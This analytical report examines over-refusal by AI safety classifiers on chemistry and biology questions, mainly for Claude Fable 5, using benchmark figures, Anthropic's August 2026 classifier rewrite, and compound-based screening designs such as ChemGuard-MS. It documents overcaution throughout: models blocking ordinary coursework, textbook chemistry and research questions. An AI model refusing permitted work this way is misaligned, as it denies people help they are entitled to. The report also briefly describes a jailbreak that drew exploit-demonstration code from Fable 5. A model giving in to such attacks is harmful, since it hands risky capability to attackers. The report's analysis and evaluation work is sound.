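The gap between the two exams may exist because the harmless list covers school chemistry but very little at graduate level, so a classifier's training data includes many harmless questions like MMLU's and few like GPQA's. Harder questions may also use more of the harmful list's vocabulary, such as "synthesis" and "purification".

Anthropic tested its explanation, that the classifiers understand too little chemistry, by comparing classifiers of different sizes. It set each one's threshold so that they all caught the same share of attacks. The larger ones generally blocked fewer questions from both exams. They were apparently all trained on the same examples, and if so, a gap in the list can't explain why the larger ones did better.

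That is good evidence that ability matters, but Anthropic compared the classifiers at a setting where each caught only 20% of attacks, whereas the finished system stopped about 95%. A classifier can catch that few with a high threshold, so it wrongly flags only the harmless requests it scores as most likely to be harmful. The advantage of size might be larger or smaller at the strict setting that users would face.

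The two explanations are also compatible, since a more capable classifier can learn from a few examples that graduate chemistry is usually harmless, while a weaker one needs the list to cover it. To separate the two effects, Anthropic could keep the classifier's size constant, add graduate-level entries to the harmless list and test on GPQA again. Anthropic gave no GPQA figure for its preliminary experiments with extra harmless categories.

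### An anonymous test of Claude Fable 5

The 2025 classifiers were a research system. The newer figures mostly concern Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released in June 2026, whose classifiers treat biology and chemistry as a single area. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that, at launch, Anthropic said these classifiers left more than 95% of sessions unaffected.

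*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, which was online by 11 June, describes a test of 120 MMLU questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43 of them (36%). Claude Opus 4.8, an older model used as the control, answered all 120.

With only 15 questions per subject, chance could have changed the rates a lot. The usual formula for a margin of error works badly for small samples, so the table uses the Wilson interval. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ questions, it runs between

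$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $z = 1.96$ gives 95% confidence.

| Subject | Blocked | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 100% | 80–100% |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 73% | 48–89% |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 60% | 36–80% |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 53% | 30–75% |
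| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0% | 0–20% |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 | 0% | 0–8% |
| All subjects | 43 of 120 | 36% | 28–45% |

The true rate for college chemistry could easily be 40% or 75% rather than the measured 60%, but it is very unlikely to be near 5%. The overall 36% means less because it depends on which subjects the tester chose. Without mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, it would have been 57%.

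One of the blocked chemistry questions was about why infrared spectroscopy is useful for determining the structure of organic molecules. The principles of spectroscopy are on the harmless list that Anthropic published in 2025. Another was about how many phases can be in equilibrium in a three-component mixture, which is standard textbook material. Under the prompt's instructions, the model would have answered either question with a single letter.

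The test has no named author, which is a reason for caution, but its method is simple. Every question used the same prompt, and a script counted blocks from the error messages, so nobody had to judge what counted as a refusal. The control ran through the same software, so the software or the prompt alone is unlikely to have caused the blocks.

The tester took the first 15 questions in each subject instead of a random sample, and the intervals don't account for any bias this caused. The questions went through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, whose built-in instructions may have affected the classifier. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Claude Code also automatically passed flagged prompts to Opus 4.8 and recorded the switch only in a separate log entry. If that happened to any of the 77 answered questions, the test undercounted blocks.

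### Other evidence that the pattern was real

Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in medicine. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, they gave the model 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and it refused 222 (17.4%). Two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 refused between 0% and 0.4% of questions on this and the study's other text benchmarks.

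Basic-science questions made up 92.3% of the questions that Fable 5 refused but only 45.1% of those it answered. Those shares imply that it refused about 30% of the basic-science questions and 3% of the more clinical ones. The refused questions weren't especially difficult. Of the 258 questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong, the other three models all answered 215 correctly.

This supports the anonymous test's finding that the safeguards often stopped ordinary coursework, but it doesn't confirm the figure for chemistry. A result on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, comes closer to confirming it. The Batch reports that the testing company Vals AI gave Fable 5 a score of 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when each refusal counted as a failure. The gap of nearly 38 points includes only refused questions that Opus 4.8 got right, so Fable 5 refused at least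 that share of the questions. GPQA also covers physics, which the classifiers were not designed to block, so the refusal rate for biology and chemistry together was probably higher.

### Deliberate blocks and mistakes

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) explains many of these refusals. The company launched Fable 5 with "almost all biology queries blocked", knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. Some of the blocked queries fell within what it calls a safety margin, which covers requests that are very likely benign but that it blocks as a precaution.

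The classifier was probably doing what Anthropic had trained it to do when it blocked a high-school question about giraffes and natural selection. Blocking it was still over-refusal, because the request was legitimate. A more accurate classifier would also have blocked the question, so letting it through would have required changing the rules.

Of the 43 blocks in the anonymous test, 34 were in biology, virology or medicine and fit this policy fairly well. The other nine, in chemistry, are harder to classify because Anthropic's explanation is about biology and doesn't mention a similar margin for chemistry. They may have been deliberate, since the classifiers covered both subjects, or mistakes. The error message gave no reason beyond an apparent violation of the usage policy, so it doesn't show which they were.

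A wider boundary probably explains much of the difference from 2025. The earlier classifiers blocked 1.50% of MMLU's chemistry questions, while Fable 5's safeguards blocked nine of 15 questions from the same benchmark's college chemistry section. The two tests differed in other ways, but Anthropic's classifiers are unlikely to have become so much worse at understanding chemistry in a year and a half.

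All of these tests predate the August update. Anthropic says the update cut biology-related fallbacks, in which the system hands a question to a less capable model, by about 85%. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described the 85% more narrowly, as a reduction for benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. Neither announcement gives a figure for chemistry. The update may have affected chemistry much less, or more, so reducing the June rate by 85%, to 9% of college chemistry questions, would not give a reliable estimate of how many Fable now blocks.

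### Requests to make harmless molecules

The newest chemistry-specific figures come from a company that runs an automated laboratory. In *onepot-Bench 0*, Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026) asked eleven models how to synthesise 50 benign molecules, among many other targets. These questions are much closer to what a working chemist would ask than exam questions are. They submitted the paper on 3 August, four days before Anthropic announced its update.

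The researchers counted a response as a clean refusal if it contained no relevant chemistry. If a response began to help and then stopped, because the model changed course or a safeguard cut it off, they recorded it separately and left it out of the refusal rate. This makes sense for dangerous molecules, where the main worry is what the model has already revealed, but for harmless ones the rate omits cases where a chemist could legitimately complain about getting half an answer.

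The two figures can be combined. If $d$ is the share of responses that stopped partway and $r$ is the refusal rate among the rest, the share that the model failed to complete is

$$u = d + (1-d)\,r.$$

The ranges below cover low, medium and high reasoning effort (how much reasoning the model does before it answers). The last column is approximate because the published rates are averages over four ways of writing each molecule.

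| Model | Clean refusals | Stopped partway | Not completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 92–96% | 8–14% | 93–97% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 26–39% | 5–32% | 42–50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3–7% | 9–21% | 13–23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5–8% | 0–4% | 6–12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0–4% | 0–4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With more effort, Fable 5 seems mostly to have stopped earlier rather than become more cautious. Its clean refusals rose from 26% at low effort to 39% at high effort, but the share of responses that stopped partway fell from 32% to 5%, and the total share it failed to complete dropped from about 50% to 42%.

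With only 50 molecules, a rate near 40% has a margin of error of about 13 points. Effort levels therefore can't be compared with confidence, but the difference between Fable 5 and Opus 5 is far larger than this margin. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that questions about biology and chemistry do not trigger a fallback on Opus 5. Its 0% therefore probably reflects the model's own behaviour, and much of Fable 5's higher rate probably comes from its classifiers.

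A rate of 0% is not enough to recommend a model, since a system that refuses nothing achieves it too. Wang and colleagues therefore also calculate an index,

$$A = \sqrt{c\,q},$$

where $c$ is the share of benign targets that the model helps with and $q$ is its average refusal rate on controlled or hazardous ones. The index is zero for a model that refuses everything and for one that refuses nothing. Muse Spark refused almost every hazardous target but also about 95% of the benign ones, so it scored only about 23%. Fable 5 scored about 84% and GPT-5.5 about 85%.

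The index gives equal weight to the two kinds of error, which a developer worried about chemical weapons would not do. The hazardous targets also include drugs and substances banned in sport, so a high score doesn't show that a model is good at recognising chemical weapons.

A second part of the benchmark contained 800 questions about the properties of molecules, such as their weight or the number of rings they contain. Fable 5 refused 38 of these (5%) at low effort and 75 (9%) at high effort. Wang and colleagues worked out most of the correct answers with free software, so the refusals withheld very little that people couldn't find out another way.

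Most of these refusals concerned biologics, medicines made from large biological molecules. At high effort, Fable 5 scored 60% on biologics when refusals counted as wrong, and 95% when Opus 5 answered the refused questions. For the other groups of molecules, the two scores differed by at most four points. Safeguards aimed at biology may therefore cause some of the over-refusal that chemists encounter.

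One might expect the harmless molecules that a system refuses to be those that look like dangerous ones. *SafeMol* (2026) tested this for a chemistry model trained to refuse hazardous requests, using the Tanimoto similarity of two molecules:

$$T(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the sets of small structural fragments that each molecule contains. The score ranges from 0 for two molecules with no fragments in common to 1 for two with the same fragments. The model's over-refusals were not strongly correlated with similarity to the hazardous molecules in its training data. This result comes from a single model that refused questions itself, without a separate classifier, so it may not apply to other systems. Still, it means that developers shouldn't look for false positives only among molecules that closely resemble known agents.

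### What general benchmarks leave out

Developers often measure over-refusal with general benchmarks such as XSTest and OR-Bench. These are good at detecting systems that overreact to alarming words or sensitive subjects, and developers can use them to compare many models on the same questions. According to *BioTIER* (2026), OR-Bench tested 32 models and found that the models that blocked more toxic prompts also tended to reject more benign ones.

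But the general benchmarks barely test chemistry. OR-Bench has about 80,000 prompts in ten categories, which Noever and McKee list as deception, harassment, harmful content, hate, illegal activity, privacy, self-harm, sexual content, unethical behaviour and violence. Some prompts may mention chemicals, but none of the categories is scientific, so developers don't get a separate score for science.

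Anthropic's 2025 results show that a good result on OR-Bench can be misleading about chemistry. The classifiers stayed within the limit the company had set for that benchmark but still flagged 26% of GPQA's chemistry questions. XSTest can mislead in a similar way because it tests harmless prompts that contain alarming words. The question that Fable 5's safeguards blocked, about phases in a mixture, contains no such words, so a system could do very well on XSTest and still block it.

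Some newer benchmarks come closer to measuring over-refusal on chemistry questions. *BioTIER* describes FORTRESS, which pairs hostile prompts with benign counterparts in several areas, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and scores models on both. FalseReject, which provides training data as well as a test, covers 44 categories of safety risk. Pairing prompts makes it harder for a system to get a good score by refusing everything or nothing. But the pairs still don't measure how often a system blocks routine questions from process chemists unless they include such questions.

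### Benchmarks of scientific refusals

The main difficulty with science benchmarks is deciding which questions are benign. Noever and McKee's 2025 benchmark mixed ordinary questions about controlled substances with questions about making them stronger. Refusing is sometimes the correct response to these questions, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 73% refusal rate is not a false-positive rate. DualChem has the same problem because its questions are deliberately ambiguous.

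*SciHazard* (2026) separates benign scientific queries from harmful ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused a larger share of the benign queries (74.8%) than of the harmful ones (54.5%). DeepSeek-R1 refused the two at nearly the same rate, 54.7% of the benign queries and 53.7% of the harmful ones. GPT-5.4 refused 26.0% of the benign queries.

These rates can't be typical of everyday science. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused three-quarters of all harmless scientific questions, students and researchers would have found it useless. Wang and colleagues also found that Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, two other Claude models without Fable's safeguards, refused none of the benign synthesis requests in their study. The benign queries in *SciHazard* are probably much closer to dangerous subjects than an average question is. Its results are therefore more useful for judging how well a model tells similar requests apart than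 for estimating how often a scientist will be refused.

Several other recent benchmarks cover biology. *RefusalBench* (2026) argues that ranking models by their raw refusal rate puts them in the wrong order. It has 141 research prompts and a separate set of 15 that a well-behaved model should refuse, so it can distinguish a model that rarely refuses anything from one that refuses only what it should. But 15 prompts give only a rough estimate, since a model that refused all of them could still, by the Wilson formula, have a true refusal rate as low as 80%.

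*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) gave AI agents 107 tasks, some routine and some written to test their safeguards, and recorded whether the model or the provider's filter refused. For most combinations of model and software, the filter caused more refusals than the model did. Systems that refused more of the suspicious tasks also refused more of the routine ones. Both findings fit what happened with Fable 5. They are also a reason to test the complete product, because testing the model alone would miss most of these refusals.

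Developers' own safety reports don't always measure over-refusal on chemistry questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, says in its summary that the model rarely over-refused benign requests on sensitive topics. Anthropic ran that evaluation on Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards for vetted users. The result is reassuring about the model's own behaviour, but it doesn't measure how often the classifiers block requests from Fable 5.1 users. OpenAI's published rates for benign requests to GPT-6 Astra cover biology, not chemistry.

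## Rewriting the boundary after release

A developer that finds its classifier blocking harmless chemistry can add the blocked topics to the harmless list, generate new examples and retrain. Anthropic reported that this reduced false positives in preliminary experiments for its 2025 classifiers, but gave no figures. The best-documented revision of a classifier already in public use came in August 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the constitution behind Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards. Because it concerned biology, that revision is a better guide to how the process works than to what chemists can now ask.

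### The revision cycle

Anthropic's advice from 2025 and its account of the 2026 rewrite describe much the same cycle:

1. The developer finds harmless topics that the current classifier tends to flag, using test questions, ordinary traffic and users' complaints.
2. It decides which of these topics to allow, ideally with advice from people who work on them.
3. It adds those topics to the harmless list, and a language model writes new training examples from the entries.
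4. It retrains the classifier on the new data and sets the threshold again.
5. It checks that the new classifier still catches harmful requests.

Suppose paramedics complain that they can't get answers about cleaning patients after a chemical spill, a subject missing from the list Anthropic published in 2025. Adding an entry on decontamination is quick, but checking the result takes longer. Questions about removing a toxic chemical share much of their vocabulary with questions about using it, so the new examples may lower the classifier's scores for both. Anthropic recommends testing each new classifier against the last one, since a new classifier can look better overall and still be much weaker against one type of jailbreak.

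The cycle also tends to fix common topics first. If topic $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of harmless requests, and the classifier flags a share $f_k$ of the requests on that topic, the overall false-positive rate is

$$F = \sum_k w_k f_k.$$

Suppose everyday health questions are 2% of harmless requests and the classifier flags half of them, which adds one percentage point to the overall rate $F$. Paramedics' questions about decontamination might be 0.01% of requests, so flagging 90% of them would add only 0.009 points. Correcting the errors on health questions would lower $F$ about a hundred times as much. A developer that watches only $F$ has little reason to correct the errors on paramedics' questions, even though the classifier flags nearly all of them.

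### Fable 5 launches with most biology blocked

Anthropic used to aim its classifiers at a small set of dangers. "We're trying to really narrowly target the most pernicious," its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said in TIME's 2025 article *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. He said the company wasn't trying to block help with every biological weapon that might kill people.

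By the time it released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Anthropic was no longer certain that a narrow block was enough. It worried that well-resourced groups would use its models for high-risk biological research, and the models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, they outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. Anthropic therefore routed most of Fable 5's biology and chemistry requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

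The new classifiers ran alongside the older ones for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) said in Fable 5's system card that it had put robustness and coverage first so that it could launch sooner, and would work on precision afterwards.

Users noticed at once. The Chinese technology site IT之家 summarised a test by The Verge in which Fable 5 refused basic biology questions (*Anthropic最强AI模型Claude Fable 5拒绝回答基础生物问题*, 2026). The model wouldn't describe a cell membrane or explain what mitochondria are, what causes hay fever or how asthma drugs work. It sometimes answered "What is DNA?" Opus 4.8 answered nearly everything that Fable 5 refused. Silicon Canals reports that Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

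Anthropic already knew how to write an exception for some of these questions. In 2025 it published a list of harmless topics for a chemical weapons classifier, which included the chemistry of photosynthesis and cellular respiration. Respiration is the main thing pupils learn about mitochondria. The slow part was presumably training a classifier to allow such questions and still withstand determined attacks.

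### The August rewrite

Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on 12 June, after the US government put export controls on it, and restored access on 1 July (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The public therefore used the model with the broad version of the biology safeguards for only about five and a half weeks before the update in early August.

Anthropic says it spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution and set out the benign uses in detail. It asked internal and external experts to comment on the changes. It then produced new training data from the revised constitution, retrained the classifier and checked that it would still generally flag harmful content and dual-use research. The company reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its own testing.

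| Requests | At launch in June | After the August update |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting lab results, understanding symptoms | Mostly blocked | Far fewer fallbacks |
| Learning biology | Mostly blocked | Far fewer fallbacks |
| Clinical tasks for healthcare professionals | Mostly blocked | More help available |
| Virology, toxicology, drug and molecular design | Mostly blocked | Still largely blocked |
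| Chemistry | Mostly blocked, by Anthropic's account | No separate account published |

The boundary is now roughly between learning or using biology and doing research in it. Anthropic says Fable 5 still isn't usable for professional biology research or drug development, and that it wants to serve people who do this work through programmes for vetted researchers instead of loosening the general classifier.

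It defends this line with examples in which harmless and harmful research need the same work. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, came from research on toxic components of snake venom. A request for help with either project could look much like one from someone who wanted a weapon, and more detailed rules wouldn't remove that resemblance.

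### What is public about chemistry

In the anonymous June test, the safeguards blocked nine of 15 college chemistry questions. Those blocks were probably deliberate, since Anthropic had said in its launch announcement that most chemistry requests would fall back. Still, the safeguards seem to have covered chemistry less completely than biology. IT之家 reported that Fable 5 was noticeably more open about chemistry and briefly described a well-known explosive without explaining how to make it.

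The changes Anthropic described in August applied only to biology. Two of the subjects it kept restricted, toxicology and molecular design, overlap heavily with chemistry. Toxicologists were also among the professionals missing from the 2025 harmless list.

Anthropic's current help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, is unclear on this point. Its list of restricted subjects includes biology but not chemistry. However, the page later includes chemistry requests among those that Fable models pass to Opus 5, so some chemistry evidently still triggers the classifiers.

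Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, published in August, presents protein design and analytical chemistry as typical of early drug development. It also says that the company's most capable model currently blocks research tasks in the life sciences. Analytical chemists who work on drugs may therefore run into the biology restrictions, while those who test paint or drinking water may not.

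None of these documents lists the chemistry that Fable models allow or shows how often the models block it, so readers can't tell from them whether the August update changed anything for process chemistry.

### The safety margin

Anthropic illustrates the update with a diagram that orders requests from left to right as clearly benign, very likely benign, dual-use and clearly harmful. The classifier allows everything to the left of a boundary and blocks everything to the right. Without a safety margin, the boundary would be where dual-use content begins. Fable 5's boundary was far to the left of that point at launch. The August update moved it to the right but left some margin.

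The reasoning is the same as for setting a threshold. A developer that considers missing a harmful request thousands of times worse than wrongly blocking a harmless one will block some requests that are almost certainly benign.

Anthropic has two good arguments for a wide margin. The simpler one is that, by the company's estimate, waiting for more precise biology safeguards would have delayed Fable 5's release by weeks or months. That estimate is believable, since the improved classifier arrived about eight weeks after launch. Most users wouldn't have gained anything from the wait, because Anthropic's early data showed no fallback in more than 95% of sessions.

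The other argument for a wide margin is that it limits the harm when someone gets past the classifier. In its June post about cybersecurity, Anthropic points out that many jailbreaks are narrow, unlocking only one specific behaviour. If the boundary is right at the edge of the dangerous content, even a minor breach reaches something dangerous, whereas with a wide margin the same breach reaches only requests that were probably benign. The margin doesn't help much against a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, but Anthropic knew of none for Fable 5 at the time.

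The company had a recent case to support this. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic repeated the work with other models, including much weaker ones, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. The breach had given access to a borderline task but no unusual capability. It still prompted the government's export controls, so a minor breach can have serious consequences for the developer even when it does little for an attacker.

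Anthropic's response revised the boundary in the other direction. It trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and accepted that this classifier would flag benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

The argument about breaches depends on danger rising gradually from left to right, so that a small breach leads only to slightly riskier content. This may be less true of chemistry, where replacing one compound's name with another can turn an ordinary request into a dangerous one. Anthropic has published no comparable example from chemistry or biology.

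The August update may also have changed the margin, but the diagram doesn't show whether it did. Protection against small breaches may not have changed much if the boundary moved only because the classifier got better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones, but some of that protection is gone if Anthropic moved the boundary by accepting more risk. Anthropic credits the better classifier, but it gives no measurements that would distinguish between the two explanations.

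### Complaints from researchers

Scientists can answer arguments about catastrophe with little more than their own lost time, and individual complaints are easy to dismiss as anecdotes. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some benign requests tripped the safeguards and that some sessions stopped partway through a task. Such an interruption is more disruptive than one unanswered question, since the user may have to repeat work that the model had nearly finished.

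The most detailed complaint since the update concerns a different model, Claude Opus 5.5, which refused the laboratory question that Constantinides and Quick asked in September. Opus 5 and four open-weight (downloadable) models answered it. According to bede.im, Quick, an expert in the method, gave Opus 5's report 75% and the open-weight models' reports between 60% and 85%, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did. The refusal cost two cents, half the price of the cheapest complete answer.

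The refusal may have been intended. The software showed Constantinides a message that Opus 5.5 had stronger safeguards because it was more capable, and a boundary like Fable 5's might well block a question about a laboratory method used in research. If so, a developer can loosen the rules for one model in August and release another with tighter rules in September, and a scientist who upgrades loses answers that the older model still gives.

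Constantinides and Quick also complain that Claude's safeguards are erratic, even within a single release, and this complaint is harder to defend against. They report that in the same week, Opus refused questions about the structure of DNA and about a basic term in sequence analysis, but freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. A safety margin is supposed to block the mildest requests last. If the safeguards stopped a question about DNA and let through one about viruses, they were making mistakes in both directions.

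The refusal probably didn't make anybody safer, because anyone who wanted the answer could get one of similar quality from a model with no such block. Anthropic is concerned with help that people can't find elsewhere, and an answer to this question doesn't seem to qualify. That reasoning may not extend to long research projects, where a stronger model could be much more useful than a weaker one. Developers could still use the same comparison to choose entries for the harmless list, since blocking a type of question protects very little if several open-weight models answer it as well as the guarded model does.

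### What the 85% leaves out

Anthropic's main published result for the August update is the drop in fallbacks, from which readers can infer almost nothing about missed harmful requests. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 biology requests, ten are harmful, and the launch classifier flags 9,000, including all ten. If the new classifier flags 1,350 and still includes all ten, fallbacks fall by 85.0%. If it misses five of the ten and is otherwise identical, they fall by 85.1%, and the company could report "about 85%" in either case.

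On that side, Anthropic says only that it verified the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. It doesn't give a miss rate or the size of the test. The size matters because a classifier can pass a small test by luck. If its true miss rate is $m$, the chance that it catches all of $n$ independent harmful requests is $(1-m)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

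$$m \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

so a perfect result on 300 harmful requests would still be compatible with a miss rate of about 1%.

Anthropic has published both kinds of figure before. Its 2025 paper reported the share of jailbreaks stopped alongside the increase in refusals, and in June 2026 the company gave the 99% figure for the cybersecurity fix. It could publish a miss rate for biology without revealing which requests got through.

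A classifier can also flag fewer requests because its rules have changed, without becoming more accurate. In September, Anthropic announced about 60% fewer interventions from its cybersecurity safeguards and said this was partly because it now allowed Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, which it had previously blocked. The August update to the biology safeguards probably also combined rule changes with better accuracy. Either can help users, but only better accuracy lets through more harmless requests without letting through more harmful ones.

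Anthropic also narrowed its definition of "false positive". In August, it counted very low-risk requests inside the safety margin as false positives. In the September system card for Fable 5.1, it defined false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block", which would exclude anything blocked deliberately, such as a hospital toxicologist's request.

This makes it hard to interpret Anthropic's claim on the help page that biology was among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates as of September. The company doesn't give the rate. If it doesn't count deliberate blocks as false positives, the rate could be very low even if the classifier blocked requests from most professional biologists.

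### Should constitutions be public?

Outsiders could resolve some of these doubts by reading the constitution. A toxicologist, for example, could see whether the rules exclude toxicology on purpose. Anthropic itself says one advantage of its method is that people can understand a classifier's intended behaviour by examining the categories, but it hasn't published the 2026 constitution. In its announcements, it names some allowed and restricted subjects but doesn't identify the experts who commented or say whether any were chemists.

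The case for keeping the exceptions secret is that a detailed list would help attackers disguise dangerous requests. Anthropic says sophisticated attackers already make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

The risk depends on how specific the published text is. Saying that a classifier blocks the production of scheduled chemicals reveals little, since a public treaty names the chemicals and anyone would expect the block. Saying that it allows food preservation reveals even less. Wording near the boundary, such as the limit on detail in answers about decontamination, is sensitive because an attacker could write a request to fit it.

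Keeping the boundary secret also has limits as a defence, because people learn something about it every time a classifier blocks them. Anthropic seems to expect attackers to exploit this. Its help page says that, to disrupt coordinated attacks, it charges for requests that the biology classifiers block before any answer begins, so scientists also pay when their harmless questions are blocked this way.

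There is a little evidence that a system can withstand attacks from people who know something about how it works. Anthropic told the people attacking its 2025 prototype how the system was built, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. But the test was lenient because the prototype refused so much, and knowing a system's architecture is different from knowing its rules.

Developers can also disclose that a safeguard exists without publishing its rules. Fable 5 launched with a hidden safeguard meant to keep it from helping develop rival AI models. After widespread criticism, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make the safeguard visible, and a spokesperson said, "We made the wrong tradeoff". Users who don't know that a safeguard has affected an answer can't report a mistake, so developers don't get the reports that prompt revisions.

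Developers can show the full rules to a few outsiders in confidence, as OpenAI did when it gave policy wording to the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic has promised the US government early access to its safeguards as well as its models, and government researchers tested both the old and new cybersecurity classifiers in June. Such testers are well suited to finding attacks that get through, but they have less reason to notice that a list of harmless chemistry omits decontamination. Developers would therefore also need to show the list to toxicologists, emergency planners and industrial chemists.

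On balance, developers should publish the topics on both lists, with false-positive and miss rates for each, and keep the detailed wording near the boundary for confidential reviewers. This would give attackers little they couldn't guess. Anthropic already does part of this for biology by naming virology, toxicology and molecular design as restricted, so a virologist at least knows to use another model. It has given chemists no equivalent list for Fable.

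## Judging the requested action and the compound instead of the topic

A classifier that restricts the whole topic of toxicology blocks both a poisoner who asks how to make a poison and a hospital toxicologist who asks how its antidote works. The main technical alternative is to judge separately what the user wants done and how hazardous the compound is. A request to explain a nerve agent's effects passes because the user only wants an explanation, and a request to make soap passes because soap is harmless. The system blocks a request only if the user wants to make or obtain something dangerous.

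The verbs in Anthropic's published lists suggest a distinction between the requested action and the compound, but a classifier trained on those lists gives a single score that doesn't show which of the two raised it.

### Boundaries drawn by the compound

Zhang and colleagues' training data separated legitimate from illegal requests only by the compound, since both kinds asked for the steps of a synthesis. When they trained and tested a version on structural notation instead of names, it blocked 91% of the illegal requests but allowed only 34% of the legitimate ones. The version that used names allowed 64% of the legitimate requests.

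Software can look up a compound instead of relying on a model's memory. *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* describes ChemCrow, an early chemistry agent (a language model that can operate chemistry software). When a user asks how to make a compound, ChemCrow checks it against the Convention's three Schedules and a list of export-controlled weapons precursors. It stops if it finds a match. Otherwise, it scores the compound's structural similarity to the listed ones from 0 to 1 and gives a warning if the score is above 0.35. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, lists these checks as possible safety gates, along with human approval of high-risk actions.

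A lookup still makes both kinds of error. ChemCrow would block synthesis questions from legitimate manufacturers of Schedule 3 chemicals, and it could miss some scheduled chemicals. *Highlighting the Importance of Authentic Reference Chemicals in the Unambiguous Identification*, a paper on laboratory testing for the OPCW, points out that the Convention lists classes of chemicals rather than every relevant chemical, so a list of individual compounds can omit members of a listed class.

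### How ChemGuard-MS combines the two judgements

Shao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ChemGuard-MS*, describe a more developed system, published in November 2026. They designed it for language models connected to laboratory tools, where allowing a request could start a real operation. A small language model sorts requests into four kinds:

- Descriptive requests ask what a compound is or does.
- Protective requests ask how to handle it safely or prevent harm from it.
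- Transformative requests ask how to make or change it.
- Acquisition requests ask how to obtain it.

Shao and colleagues call the last two kinds operational. They trained the sorting model to judge the action regardless of the compound, which directly addresses the problem of classifiers reacting to an alarming name. Before training, adding a compound's identity to a request changed the model's verdict in 11.4% of cases. For an intermediate version of the trained model, the figure was only 0.06%.

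Another part of the system judges the compound. It checks a registry, which in the main test was a partial list of substances controlled by US federal law. It also calculates four scores: structural similarity to regulated compounds, similarity in physical properties, and two predictions of whether the compound acts on any of twelve targets in the human body. To put the scores on one scale, the system compares each with the scores of $n$ ordinary compounds:

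$$p_j = \frac{1 + k_j}{n + 1}, \qquad S = -\sum_{j=1}^{4} \ln p_j.$$

Here $k_j$ is the number of ordinary compounds that score at least as high on measure $j$. If 99 of 999 do, $p_j$ is 0.1 and the measure adds 2.3 to the total $S$. If only nine do, it adds 4.6. The system flags a compound when $S$ is above a threshold, chosen so that no more than 5% of a second set of ordinary compounds exceed it. The 5% limit resembles Anthropic's limit on false positives, except that it applies to compounds instead of conversations.

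Structural similarity to a risky compound is, alone, a weak sign of danger. For a separate test, Shao and colleagues found 100 compounds that each had at least six toxicity assays on record and had been inactive in all of them. Each scored between 0.40 and 0.69 for structural similarity to a compound in their collection of risky ones. ChemCrow would warn about any compound that similar to one on its own lists.

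The sorting model judges each request in two phrasings, one plain and one academic. The system then applies this rule:

| Requested action | Compound flagged | Evidence incomplete | Compound cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive or protective in both phrasings | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| The two phrasings get conflicting verdicts | Intercept | Review | Review |
| Operational in both phrasings | Intercept | Review | Allow |

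Inputs that the system can't process go to review before the table applies. Both "review" and "intercept" keep the tools from running, but a review leaves the decision open.

The first row covers many of the people whom Anthropic's 2025 list leaves out. A paramedic could ask how to clean a patient after exposure to any chemical, however dangerous, because the question is protective.

Using two phrasings reduces one error and increases the other. If $E_p$ and $E_a$ are misreadings of the plain and academic phrasings, an operational request gets into the first row only if both occur:

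$$P(E_p \cap E_a) \le \min\big(P(E_p), P(E_a)\big).$$

A harmless request drops out of the first row if the model misjudges it in either phrasing, so the probability of dropping out is at least as high as the larger of the two error rates. In the main test, the model misjudged 237 requests in the plain phrasing and 40 in the academic one, all of them descriptive. As a result, the system stopped 269 requests.

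### Results of the combined test

The main test used 82 risk compounds, which US regulators had scheduled after 2016, and 410 reference compounds from a database of biologically active molecules. Shao and colleagues inserted each compound into 64 request templates, 16 of each kind.

| Request | Allowed | Held for review | Intercepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective, any compound | 100% | 0% | 0% |
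| Descriptive, any compound | 96.6% | 2.8% | 0.6% |
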